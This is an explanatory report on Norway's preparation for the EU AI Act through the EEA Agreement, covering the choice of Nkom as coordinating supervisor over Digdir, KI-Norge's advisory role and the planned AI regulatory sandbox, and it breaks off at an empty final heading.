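# Norway's preparation for the EU AI Act and Digdir's part in it

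## How does the EU's AI Act become law in Norway?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, passed in June 2024 and being phased in over several years. Norway is not an EU member, but it belongs to the EU's single market through the EEA Agreement, a treaty that also includes Iceland and Liechtenstein, and in return it adopts a large part of EU law. The Norwegian government wants to adopt the AI Act too, and its Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance is drafting the necessary statute. The communications authority, Nkom, is to coordinate supervision. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, advises on digitalisation and runs digital services that public bodies share. It also houses KI-Norge, a national arena for AI guidance. As of November 2026, the AI Act was not yet part of the EEA Agreement, and the government had not submitted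 a Norwegian AI Act to parliament.

### What the AI Act regulates

How strict the rules are depends on what people use a system for. *AI Act*, a summary by the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans have applied in the EU since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The second level, high risk, includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores loan applicants. Makers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, train on good-quality data, document the system and design it so that a human can follow what it does and step in. The rules for limited-risk systems are mostly about openness. People should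 know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. The Act has no specific requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spell checkers, photo filters and the AI in computer games.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those underneath ChatGPT or Claude, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Their makers must keep technical documentation up to date and give developers who build on the models the information they need. Makers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those that have especially powerful capabilities or that the Commission designates.

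The Act also divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Most of the burden falls on providers. The Norwegian law firm BAHR points out in *The EU AI Act*, its guide for asset managers, that the roles attach to each system separately, so one company can hold both, and that a firm can move from one role to the other almost without noticing. A firm that orders a tailor-made chatbot and puts its own name on it, for example, may have become a provider.

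### The route through the EEA Agreement

An EU regulation applies in Sweden or Germany without the national parliament having to adopt it, but it has no legal force in Norway until several bodies have acted.

The first step is to decide whether the act belongs under the EEA Agreement. The Commission did not mark its 2021 proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. The Council, where the EU's governments meet, marked it as relevant in its common position of December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group came to the same conclusion in the autumn of 2023. This history is in the government's EEA note, a memo that Norwegian ministries write on EU acts that concern the country. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, contains the December 2024 version of the note. Norway had sent the Commission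 its views on the proposal during the EU's consultation, but as a non-member it had no vote.

An act can also be relevant to the EEA only in part. The EEA Agreement covers the single market and leaves out police and justice cooperation, border control, and foreign and security policy. The ministry therefore started from the view that the AI Act's provisions on law enforcement and criminal procedure fall outside the agreement. It planned to examine with the Ministry of Justice whether they might apply to Norway through the Schengen cooperation on open borders instead. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the AI Act relies on, is also not part of the EEA Agreement. The ministry saw little problem with this, since the Charter largely matches the European Convention on Human Rights.

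The two sides then negotiate adaptations. Article 7 of the EEA Agreement requires Norway to make a regulation part of its law as it stands, so Norwegian officials cannot remove articles or add milder ones. They can seek changes only through adaptation texts, which are included in the decision that adds the act to the Agreement. The EEA Joint Committee, made up of representatives of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, makes that decision. The last three are called the "EEA EFTA states" because they also belong to the European Free Trade Association. Switzerland, the association's fourth member, is not in the EEA.

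The Joint Committee's decision is enough for some acts, but Article 103 of the EEA Agreement lets a state complete its own constitutional procedures before such a decision binds it. The government has concluded that the AI Act requires this because the Act calls for changes to Norwegian statutes and has budgetary and organisational consequences. The ministry expected that even an existing agency would need more resources to supervise the new rules. Norway's representative can agree to the AI Act in the Joint Committee, but the decision will not bind Norway until the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, consents.

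Even after that consent, Norway needs a statute to impose the regulation's duties on companies. The central provision of the draft Norwegian AI Act (KI-loven) would make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law, according to *Høringssvar* (2025), the consultation reply from the technology industry group TEK Norge. The Storting will therefore have very little say over what counts as a high-risk system, but the statute must also settle what the EU left to each country, including who supervises AI. Norway must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which deals with the bodies that certify them. The EU regulation requires these authorities to be independent. Norway must also make fines possible, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

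### Who would supervise a Norwegian model developer?

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, and Norway can appoint its own. But under Articles 88 to 93, only the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Article 75 also moves supervision to the EU level when the same company has made both a model and the system built on it. Without changes, these articles would let an EU institution inspect and punish a company in Norway, which is not an EU member. In the 2024 note, the ministry called Article 75 a transfer of authority that needs an adaptation text, and it saw the same need for the Commission's exclusive powers. A smaller adaptation concerns high-risk systems used by the police, border authorities and courts. The AI Act has data protection authorities supervise these systems, but justice lies outside the EEA Agreement.

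Under the EEA's usual two-pillar system, EU bodies exercise their powers inside the EU, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) exercises the corresponding powers in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Norwegian government's annotated list of EU acts from July 2026 includes a recent example from finance (Regjeringen, 2026). A regulation gives the EU's securities markets authority powers over the administrators of financial benchmarks, and the Joint Committee's decision gives ESA equivalent powers in the EFTA states. In a passage on capital markets in its programme for European affairs, *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* (Regjeringen, 2026), the government insisted that solutions for incorporating EU acts must always stay within the two pillars. If the AI Act is incorporated in the same way, ESA would hold the Commission's powers over a Norwegian provider of general-purpose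 models.

That is the likely outcome, but it isn't settled. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a separate regulation on how it will use these powers. The ministry's EEA note on that regulation, dated 12 November 2026 and reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaves the question open, and the ministry is still assessing the necessary adaptations as part of the work on incorporating the AI Act itself.

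The same July regulation indicates what ESA would be taking on. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the provider not to log the evaluators' activity where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation depend on this. It can bring in outside experts, but must check their independence. If it sees an urgent risk of serious harm, it can act before opening a formal case, for instance by keeping a model off the market. At the end of a case, it can fine the provider. This work requires people who can test large AI models, and the negotiators will have to decide whether ESA should have its own or rely on the AI Office for the technical work.

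The practical stakes are small for now, since the ministry says there are few or no Norwegian providers of such models. A Norwegian company that did offer one in the EU would have to deal with the Commission anyway, like any company from outside the union. The adaptation would settle who may make binding decisions about a model offered in Norway.

### Where incorporation stands

In December 2024 the government wrote that Norway would prioritise rapid implementation so that its rules would not diverge from the EU's. In the November 2026 note, the ministry reported that the AI Act was not yet in the EEA Agreement and that it had not set a final date for the Norwegian law. Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, had told the news agency NTB in August that the government hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. But the timing depended partly on negotiations with the EU over adaptations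 and incorporation, Tung wrote in a reply in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). BAHR thinks the law is rather unlikely to enter into force before the middle of 2027.

Meanwhile, the EU keeps adding to the rules Norway has to consider. It amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the Norwegian government opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October. Teige (2026) notes in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation changes no existing Norwegian rules. The Commission's procedural rules for general-purpose models needed a separate EEA note before the AI Act itself had entered the EEA Agreement.

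The AI Act is one of many EU acts waiting to be incorporated into the EEA Agreement. At a seminar in Brussels in September 2026, Nicolas von Lingen, who heads the Commission's unit for the EEA countries, warned Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein that they must do more to meet their obligations under the agreement. The backlog had grown from 506 acts in 2014 to 671, the highest number ever, according to Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard*. Von Lingen rejected the idea that some delay is built into the EEA, because the agreement doesn't mention any, and called the backlog a legal and political matter as well as a technical one. His warning came weeks after Icelanders voted against continuing negotiations on EU membership.

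EFTA officials blame the backlog on the volume and complexity of EU legislation. Marit Schage Andria, who directs EFTA's internal market division, told the same seminar that EFTA had registered a record 807 new acts in 2025, against 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. The EFTA states' backlog has grown by about a third while the yearly flow of new acts has roughly doubled, so they have kept up better than the backlog alone suggests. Still, some acts have been delayed for many years. Norway did not properly put a 2008 EU postal directive into its law until 2016, six years after the deadline, and Iceland took until 2025 to do so with a 2002 regulation on genetically modified food.

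The complexity argument fits the AI Act well. In its work programme for 2026, the Norwegian government writes that the EU now passes large packages that cut across sectors, with some acts clearly inside the EEA Agreement, some clearly outside and some in a grey zone. It says that more ministries therefore have to take part and that questions of national self-government come up more often. The AI Act raises questions about both the Agreement's scope and self-government, because part of it concerns policing and part of it gives powers to the Commission. The government lists reducing the backlog among its priorities, partly because Norway also wants to join EU initiatives that the Agreement does not cover, and for those it depends on the goodwill of the member states.

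### One chatbot, two customers

Suppose a software firm in Bergen launches a customer-service chatbot in October 2026 and sells it under its own name to a shop in Gothenburg and another in Trondheim. The EU's transparency rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, but because of Norway's delay they cover only the sale in Gothenburg.

The AI Act binds the firm as a provider in Gothenburg, although its office is in Norway. The firm must ensure that the shop's customers are told they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and that the chatbot's output carries a machine-readable mark showing that a machine made it. The Swedish shop, as the deployer, must label any deepfakes it publishes. It must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Both companies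 must ensure that staff who work with the system understand it well enough. Breaches of the transparency rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's duties do not apply to the shop in Trondheim as long as its chatbot serves people in Norway. The Act is not yet Norwegian law, so Nkom cannot enforce it. Tung stressed to NTB that other laws still apply to AI, and named data protection law, the Penal Code and the Copyright Act. Data protection law will matter most to the shop. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is already Norwegian law, the shop needs a legal basis for feeding names and order histories into the chatbot. It may not use more personal data than the purpose requires, and it must tell customers what happens to their data. The shop in Gothenburg has the same data protection obligations, plus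 those specific to AI, such as the duty to tell customers that no human is answering.

The AI Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it, so the customer's address doesn't reliably show whether the Act applies. If the shop in Trondheim starts delivering to Sweden and the chatbot answers Swedish buyers, the Act applies to both the shop and its supplier in Bergen for that use. In finance, according to BAHR, an AI-generated email to an investor in the EU or an AI-generated assessment of a company there can be enough. The Bergen firm cannot easily know who uses its customers' chatbots, so shipping one version with the notice switched on everywhere will probably be simpler. BAHR expects the transparency duties to be manageable for most of the asset managers it advises, and a notice in a chat window is hardly more burdensome.

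Other gaps are harder to close with a notice. An employer in Norway can run emotion-recognition software on its staff without violating the AI Act, whereas Swedish employers have faced a ban since February 2025. In Norway, the legality would depend on data protection law and any other general rules that apply. The two countries differ less on high-risk systems for now, because the EU has postponed its requirements. If the shop in Gothenburg used the chatbot to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply only from 2 December 2027. If Norway still has no statute by then, job applicants in Sweden will have protections against badly built screening tools that applicants in Norway lack.

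## Why does Nkom, and not Digdir, lead supervision?

Nkom got the role mainly because it already inspects digital products. Digdir had done more to advise others on AI, but it had little experience as a supervisor and ran digital services that an AI supervisor might one day have to inspect. This reasoning comes from *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an August 2024 study by DFØ, the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management, which advises the state on how to organise its administration. DFØ thought none of the candidates ideal, and its case against Digdir depends a good deal on which tasks one expects to matter most.

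### What the AI Act requires of a country

The AI Act works much like the EU's product safety rules for toys or lifts. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must normally assess whether it meets the requirements. Some systems instead need an assessment by an outside body, usually a commercial company. The notifying authority approves and monitors these bodies. Market surveillance authorities supervise systems once they are on sale. They can demand documents, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, require access to source code. Each country must make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact for the EU.

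The Commission originally proposed a central supervisory authority in every country. The final Act instead builds on the authorities that already inspect products, though countries may organise supervision differently. DFØ calls this a two-tier model. Sector authorities on the lower tier supervise AI in their own fields. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency, for example, would check AI in medical equipment because it already knows the equipment. DFØ expected at least 12 Norwegian supervisors to get such duties. A single authority on the upper tier coordinates the others. It tries to get them to interpret the Act in the same way, helps them with difficult technical or legal questions, and takes cases outside their fields.

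The model needs many experts because market surveillance authorities must have in-depth knowledge of AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and several other subjects. DFØ cites 2023 figures from Statistics Norway showing that nine out of ten central government agencies that had tried to recruit IT specialists had difficulty doing so.

### How DFØ went about it

In its instructions for 2024, the government asked DFØ for an independent assessment of who should supervise AI, approve the assessment bodies and handle appeals, and of what this would cost. A working group from several ministries had already suggested two tiers, and DFØ took that as its starting point. DFØ did not settle who should supervise the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and education, and that question came up again in 2025.

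Digdir helped with the study by interpreting the Act and talking to other European countries, while DFØ kept responsibility for the discussion and the recommendations. This was a little awkward, because Digdir was itself a candidate to lead supervision. But the advice went against Digdir, so its involvement can hardly have tilted the result in its favour.

DFØ read legal texts and earlier reports, sent more than 37 interview requests and held 24 interviews. It spoke to ministries, supervisors (including Digdir, Nkom and the data protection authority, Datatilsynet), and organisations for municipalities and the technology industry. Microsoft Norway was the only manufacturer it interviewed. DFØ warned that the group was not representative and that relatively few interviewees had a clear idea of how to organise supervision. The recommendation therefore rests mostly on DFØ's own reading of the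 Act and its experience of how Norwegian agencies work.

It compared the candidates on six criteria:

- how well each would serve the Act's purposes, including both safety and innovation
- the balance between independence and political control
- whether the new role would clash with existing ones
- what expertise each had or could get
- cost
- how easily the government could set up the arrangement and change it later

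DFØ argued each case in words instead of giving scores. Because so much was uncertain, it put particular weight on cost and flexibility.

### A new body, or Datatilsynet?

A new agency would have had the clearest role, because the government could have designed it around the AI Act and made coordination its main job. Spain has created such an agency. But DFØ did not know how much work there would be or what expertise it would take, and it expected the coordinating unit to be too small at first to justify its own administration. The government would also have had to decide where to put the agency, and such decisions tend to be slow and contentious in Norway. The ministries' working group had also advised building on an existing body.

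Datatilsynet, with about 60 full-time positions, was the smallest of the three existing agencies. It had guided Norway through the introduction of the General Data Protection Regulation in 2018, so it knew how to bring in a large EU law. It had also run a sandbox for AI projects since 2021. But it had limited technological expertise and little experience with product safety. Its annual report for 2023 described it as chronically short of resources.

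DFØ's main objection to Datatilsynet was that it would struggle to win enough credibility as a neutral supervisor. Interviewees doubted that an authority known for defending privacy would give proper weight to innovation or public health. These doubts came especially from industry and suppliers, whose products the authority would inspect, though people in health care and elsewhere in the public sector shared them. The study showed that some people would suspect Datatilsynet of bias, but not that it would be biased. This objection seems the weakest part of the study. The AI Act gives data protection authorities a role in supervising AI used in policing and border control, and Luxembourg has given its data protection commission the coordinating role.

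### The case against Digdir

Digdir was the largest candidate, with about 380 employees in three places, and could have moved people to AI work fairly quickly. It had technologists and lawyers who knew the field, experience coordinating across sectors, and staff who already gave advice on the AI Act. In June 2023 it published a guide to the responsible use and development of AI. Its general task of promoting digitalisation and innovation also fitted one of the Act's purposes.

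Digdir lacked practice in supervision. Its one supervisory unit, the Authority for Universal Design of ICT, checks that digital solutions meet accessibility rules. But that unit works independently of the rest of the agency, and DFØ thought that little of the unit's expertise reached other departments. Digdir also dealt mainly with the public sector and knew less about the companies that make and sell AI.

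DFØ also saw a conflict of interest. It expected Digdir's shared digital services to include AI before long. Every supervisor will probably use some AI, but most of the Act's duties fall on providers, so Digdir, which develops its own services, was more likely than other agencies to be inspected. Another authority, such as Nkom, could have inspected Digdir's services, but if Digdir led supervision, it would still have had to coordinate the work of the authority investigating it. DFØ feared that this would weaken Digdir's standing.

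Splitting Digdir in two would have removed the problem. Norway has done this before, when it moved the supervision of petroleum safety and civil aviation into separate bodies. In 2018 and 2019, the government considered moving the shared services out of Digdir, but kept them there because they helped it coordinate digitalisation. DFØ saw no sign that this would change.

Digdir also promotes AI, and an agency that urges others to use AI may find it hard to convince them that it will judge AI neutrally. DFØ also worried that a supervisory role could make Digdir more critical and interfere with its work as an adviser. Digdir and Nkom differ little in political independence. Both take instructions from the ministry, although the law exempts Nkom when it regulates the telecoms market.

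### Denmark chose its Digdir

Denmark, by contrast, gave the coordinating role to its Agency for Digital Government in April 2024. The agency is the nearest Danish equivalent of Digdir and also supplies national digital services and apps. DFØ acknowledged that an agency with both roles may understand the technology better, but noted that the Danish agency already had more supervisory duties than Digdir.

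The bill that Denmark's digitalisation minister presented to parliament in *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Olsen, 2025) would also make the data protection authority and the court administration market surveillance authorities for prohibited AI. The digitalisation agency would be the notifying authority and the contact point. Denmark is bound by the AI Act as an EU member, so its choice of that agency suggests that the Act would not have ruled Digdir out merely for running services of its own.

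The argument about experience depends on the time frame. DFØ expected guidance to take up most of the first few years and supervision to grow from about 2027. On that view, Digdir or Datatilsynet had the better background for the early years and Nkom for the later ones. DFØ judged the candidates on supervision, which it considered the central task in the long run.

### Nkom's strengths and weaknesses

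Nkom had about 170 employees. It supervises sales of radio, telecom and network equipment and checks that manufacturers have tested, documented and labelled their products as EEA rules require. The AI Act uses much the same system of product control, so DFØ thought Nkom could in principle begin supervising as soon as the supervisory function was set up. Nkom had also taken part in EU work on the technical standards that will spell out what the Act's requirements mean in practice.

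Nkom had much less experience with the people who use AI. It mostly deals with telecoms companies and had given little guidance to municipalities, which use AI in schools and welfare services. Nine in ten of its staff work in Lillesand, a small town on the south coast, where recruiting specialists may take longer than in a big city. The nearby University of Agder, which teaches technology and AI, could help with recruitment. Nkom had also just become responsible for supervising data centres and was a candidate to coordinate the EU's Digital Services Act, so it might have to take on several new tasks at once.

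Nkom's funding was a further problem because companies pay for most of its work through fees and sector taxes, whereas the state budget pays for most other supervisors. If Nkom charged companies for AI inspections, one company might have to pay for an inspection that another company, under a different authority, got for free. DFØ suggested that Nkom could charge the responsible sector authority instead.

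DFØ recommended a review after three to five years that would also consider whether to gather AI supervision in one place after all. Using an existing agency would make such a change easier.

### The decision of March 2025

Tung, the minister, aimed to decide in autumn 2024, according to Digi.no's *Nkom foreslått som regulatør av kunstig intelligens* (2024). The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance announced the decision on 26 March 2025 in *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). Nkom became the coordinating supervisor and single point of contact, as DFØ had recommended.

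The government departed further from the study in how it organised guidance. DFØ had wanted Nkom to have overall responsibility for advice on the Act and to share the work with Digdir and Datatilsynet. The ministry kept the cooperation between the three but set up KI-Norge inside Digdir to give advice and promote AI. Digdir thus kept the work it was best at, and the agency promoting AI would not also lead the supervision of it.

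Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, got the corresponding role under the AI Act. DFØ had recommended that it assess and monitor the companies that check high-risk systems, while sector authorities designated those companies and registered them with the EU. Norway already divides the work this way for pressure equipment, where Norsk akkreditering issues a certificate and the Directorate for Civil Protection then makes the designation. The ministry proposed the same split for AI in the draft law it sent for consultation on 30 June 2025.

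In its reply to that consultation, Nkom (2025) supported Norsk akkreditering's role but wanted a single authority to handle all the designations. It pointed to the EU directive on electromagnetic compatibility, for which two Norwegian authorities share the task, so a company that wants approval must send two applications and, every year, two reports. Many more authorities could be involved under the AI Act. Nkom has a good point, since Norsk akkreditering will already have made the expert assessment and the remaining work is largely paperwork.

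### Who supervises which field?

The draft law kept the two tiers but gave Nkom a large field of its own. The ministry proposed this division for high-risk systems:

| Where the AI is used | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical equipment | The authority that already inspects the product |
| Financial institutions covered by EU financial rules | Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor |
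| Law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and democratic processes, including biometrics in these fields | Datatilsynet, to the extent that the EEA Agreement covers them |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, and essential private and public services | Nkom, unless the authorities decide otherwise |

The last row gives Nkom work far outside telecoms. The welfare directorate, Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet, noted that Nav, the national welfare service, might become a provider of systems that assess people's right to benefits. Nkom would then have to check those systems.

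Nkom accepted the proposed roles for Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet and understood why the ministry wanted sector authorities to supervise products. But it questioned whether so many authorities could realistically build up specialised AI expertise. They might compete for the same few experts, and Nkom might have to coordinate supervisors that lacked the people or knowledge to do their part. Nkom suggested gathering somewhat more of the expertise itself, especially at the start, and was open to taking on more of the product supervision if sector authorities wanted that. This would make Nkom bigger, but DFØ had raised the same doubt about spreading experts across so many agencies.

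Nkom was cautious even about the fields in the last row. It saw the benefit of consistent practice but admitted that it had not traditionally supervised education, working life or social services. It asked the ministry to examine the question further once the other authorities had replied.

Industry tended to favour centralised supervision, and TEK Norge saw considerable advantages in it for business. The lawyers' association, Juristforbundet, also welcomed Nkom as coordinator but wanted the division of work to ensure specialised expertise as well as an overview.

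The equality ombud, LDO (2025), gives an example of why such expertise matters. A provider could sell a medical system for patients of all skin colours while specifying high accuracy for light skin and low accuracy for dark skin. The system might comply with the AI Act but still discriminate if patients with dark skin got worse care as a result. An inspector who only checked whether the system performed as specified would miss the problem. The ombud therefore wanted supervisors to know about bias in AI and about discrimination law.

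### What Nkom needs to do the job

DFØ roughly estimated that supervision might require 34 full-time positions and cost just under NOK 60 million a year. It assumed two extra positions at each of 12 authorities, five for the coordinator and five for the sandbox. At DFØ's rate of NOK 1.6 million per position, the coordinator's five would cost about NOK 8 million. That looks low for the duties the draft law later gave Nkom, since the same five people would have to deal with the EU, help the other authorities and inspect AI in schools, workplaces and welfare offices. Nkom told the ministry that any division of responsibility must come with enough money and expertise for itself and the sector authorities.

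Nkom's senior adviser Eckhoff, in *Norges KI-tilsyn*, expects the role to turn a traditional telecoms regulator into an "internet authority" that needs new teams of experts and long-term funding. The presentation lists recruitment and the boundaries with other supervisors among the possible difficulties. The next steps it sets out are still preparatory: building internal structures and expertise, planning guidance and taking part in EU cooperation. Nkom intends to put guidance and information ahead of fines in the first phase after the rules take effect, so its early work will overlap considerably with Digdir's.

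## What do Digdir and KI-Norge do?

Digdir advises organisations on how to use AI responsibly, and KI-Norge is the department it has set up for this work. KI-Norge also encourages companies and public bodies to use more AI. It cannot inspect or fine anyone. Its guidance is already available, and it will house the regulatory sandbox, where developers test a system under supervision before they sell it. The sandbox cannot work as intended under the AI Act until Norway has an AI law.

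### Digdir's guidance

Digdir published its first guide to responsible AI in June 2023 and now offers advice through a portal under KI-Norge's name. KI-Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, a description of the portal written for language models, lists step-by-step guides to adopting AI, examples from Norwegian public bodies, and articles on policy, ethics and regulation. The practical guidance follows the AI Act's requirements. According to the description, the portal is for public-sector employees and decision-makers, but KI-Norge is also supposed to serve private companies.

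In March 2025 Tung appointed an expert group from the public sector, business, unions and employers to write a practical guide to AI assistants for workplaces. Digdir contributed one person to the group's secretariat. According to Digdir's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, the group delivered the guide that June, with examples, checklists and advice on planning, introducing and running an assistant.

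Digdir also builds AI tools, which is moving it towards the provider role that worried DFØ. One of them, Kunnskapsassistenten ("knowledge assistant"), collects and organises information from quality-checked public sources. Staff from several ministries tried a test version in spring 2025, and Digdir concluded that it made finding and structuring information more efficient. Further development depends on the ministry deciding who will pay for the tool and who will be responsible for it.

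### From announcement to launch

When the government announced KI-Norge in March 2025, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance described it as a new, expanded expert environment within Digdir. Digdir got its detailed instructions on 27 June, in a supplement to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), the ministry's letter setting the agency's tasks for the year. KI-Norge was to be running by August 2026. It would promote AI by bringing together public bodies, companies and researchers, and give advice in cooperation with Nkom and Datatilsynet.

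The ministry promised no new money in the supplement. Instead, it asked Digdir to propose by 4 August how to move resources internally, which gave the agency just over five weeks in the middle of summer. By 15 October, the ministry wanted a draft list of all Digdir's existing AI measures, with the number of positions devoted to each, and a recommendation on which KI-Norge should take over. Digdir also had to propose how to organise and lead the new unit. The final version was due on 14 November.

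Digdir met that deadline. On 1 December it brought technologists, lawyers and specialists in innovation and public administration together in an interim organisation. This later became a regular department with permanent and borrowed staff.

Tung launched KI-Norge on 12 June 2026 with its director, Hans Christian Holte, who had previously led Nav. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, Tung said KI-Norge should help organisations that do not know whether they are allowed to use AI, do not know where to start or cannot afford consultants. In the speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, the government called competence the biggest barrier to using AI, ahead of technology and regulation.

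Holte described the plans to Kragh (2026) in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*. Many small businesses, municipalities and state enterprises are unsure which rules apply to them, and Holte wants to make AI seem clearer and safer to them. KI-Norge will also advise the government, take part in public debate and draw on the new AI research centres. It will grow gradually but stay fairly small, and work largely through others by sharing good practice and pointing people to help that already exists.

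Demand for that help is high. Only one in seven public bodies in a survey by the consultancy Ramboll felt that national authorities supported them well on AI. A small unit may not be able to meet the demand. Digdir had 475 employees and a budget of NOK 1.45 billion in 2025, but almost 82 percent of its resources went to shared services such as the login system ID-porten. About 12 percent went to digital administration, the area closest to KI-Norge's work.

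That part of the agency was already stretched. Digdir reported that new coordination tasks in 2025 made it hard to keep up the pace in all its work. Its guidance on sharing data progressed more slowly than it wanted because it had to move the staff assigned to it. KI-Norge adds to the workload because organisations that want to use AI also need advice from the rest of Digdir on data, information security and regulation.

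### What the sandbox offers

Under the AI Act, a sandbox is a time-limited project in which a developer and the authorities agree on a plan. The developer then builds, trains or tests a system while the authorities give advice and watch for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Afterwards, the authorities provide written proof of what the developer did and a report on the results.

Schultz explains in *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a Digdir presentation, that the sandbox is for providers and companies that intend to become providers, and that they must join before their system goes on the market. A municipality that just wants to buy a chatbot therefore cannot take part. Many of the hesitant organisations Holte hopes to reach are in the same position, so the portal will matter more to them than the sandbox.

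The Commission adopted detailed rules for the sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and Europalov reproduces their preamble. Authorities choose between applicants partly by how difficult the legal questions are and how much others could learn from the answers. They can also consider how new the system is and whether it benefits society. Small and medium-sized companies and public bodies take part for free unless the project involves exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay the cost of the service. Rejected applicants can appeal.

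Article 57 of the AI Act, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints, bars the authorities from fining participants for breaking the Act if the participants keep to the agreed plan and terms and follow the authorities' guidance in good faith. This protection can also cover other laws, such as data protection law, when the authority responsible for that law has helped supervise the project and given guidance on it. Developers are still liable under the ordinary rules for any damage their tests cause to others.

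Some projects may also use personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop and test systems that serve certain public interests. Schultz lists public health, safety, climate, critical infrastructure and better or more efficient public services. A company that wants to improve its advertising cannot use the sandbox to get around data protection law.

The third benefit is the sandbox report, which the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale should take into account in the developer's favour. This should speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. But under the Commission's rules, completing a sandbox project does not count as approval, and authorities do not have to presume that the system complies with the Act, so a developer who follows all the advice may still have to fix the product.

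### Datatilsynet's older sandbox

Norway already has a sandbox, which Datatilsynet has run since 2021. The government set it up as part of its national AI strategy, to help companies better understand the data protection rules, according to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025). It has since widened to cover privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general.

Slides that Digdir used around the time the sandbox opened list four conditions for taking part in it. A project had to involve AI, benefit individuals or society, stand to gain from the sandbox and have a connection to Norway. Suitable topics included the right to an explanation, fairness, anonymisation and how to use as little personal data as possible.

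The older sandbox accepts more kinds of participants because they need not be developing a product for sale. In February 2026 Datatilsynet published results from several projects in finance. One, run jointly with the financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, examined how far payment companies may share data to stop fraud, and whether the law should change. Another explored how the company behind BankID, a widely used electronic ID, could share more information with other digital services. The findings about what the law allows are useful to a whole industry.

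Datatilsynet's sandbox offers less legal protection, however. Its participants are not exempt from data protection law, as Dresner and Linkomies point out in *Norway's DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*. The new sandbox is based on the AI Act, and only that Act can give participants the protection against fines and the special permission to reuse data. Neither sandbox replaces the other. A bank that wants to know whether it may share customer data belongs in Datatilsynet's sandbox, and a company developing a credit-scoring system belongs in the new one.

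### Is the new sandbox open?

The new sandbox is not open in the form the AI Act describes, because the Act is not yet Norwegian law. The ministry has instructed the three agencies to set it up, and in 2025 they worked on its organisation and on a pilot, with Digdir in charge. But the ministry's instructions cannot change the rules on fines or personal data. The Storting has to do that by passing the Norwegian AI Act.

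The EU has postponed the deadline for its members to have a sandbox from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The new deadline does not yet bind Norway. If the government presents its bill in spring 2027 as it hopes, Norway could still stay close to the EU's schedule, though with little time to spare.

The agencies can start with pilots in the meantime. The Commission encourages EU members to do so even before they have appointed their authorities. A Norwegian pilot could offer advice and give the three agencies practice in working together. It could not protect a company against fines for breaching data protection law, which already applies. For sales only within Norway, protection against fines under the AI Act would have no effect yet, because nobody in Norway can impose them.

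A Norwegian company that plans to sell in the EU can also seek a place in a sandbox there. The Commission wants the sandboxes to be open to any provider that the AI Act covers, including those from outside the EU. But small companies get priority only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU. Unless the EEA negotiators adapt this rule, a start-up from Tromsø could have to wait behind Swedish competitors. EU countries are also supposed to recognise each other's sandbox results, but Norwegian results will not be formally covered until the rules apply in the EEA.

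### One start-up, three advisers

Suppose the Norwegian law is in force and the high-risk rules apply. A start-up in Tromsø is developing a tool that ranks job applicants, which makes the start-up a provider of a high-risk system.

The start-up might begin at KI-Norge's portal, where it can find general guides and learn whom to ask. Nkom would advise on what the AI Act requires, because the ministry has made it the guidance authority for the Act. Datatilsynet would advise on the applicants' personal data. The start-up could easily need all three at once, since choosing which CVs to train the tool on involves both the AI Act and data protection law.

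The start-up next applies to the sandbox. KI-Norge hosts the project, Nkom takes part, and Datatilsynet supervises the use of personal data. The start-up would be protected from fines if it followed the plan and the advice. It would probably have to rely on the ordinary data protection rules for its CVs, because a commercial recruitment tool does not fit easily among the public interests that allow the use of data collected for other purposes. If testing the tool harmed a real applicant, the start-up could have to pay compensation.

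Once the tool is on the market, KI-Norge has no further role. Under the draft law, Nkom would supervise AI in employment, while Datatilsynet would continue to enforce data protection law. The start-up can show Nkom the sandbox report, but Nkom can still find faults, and the tool may have changed since the test.

### Could the advice conflict?

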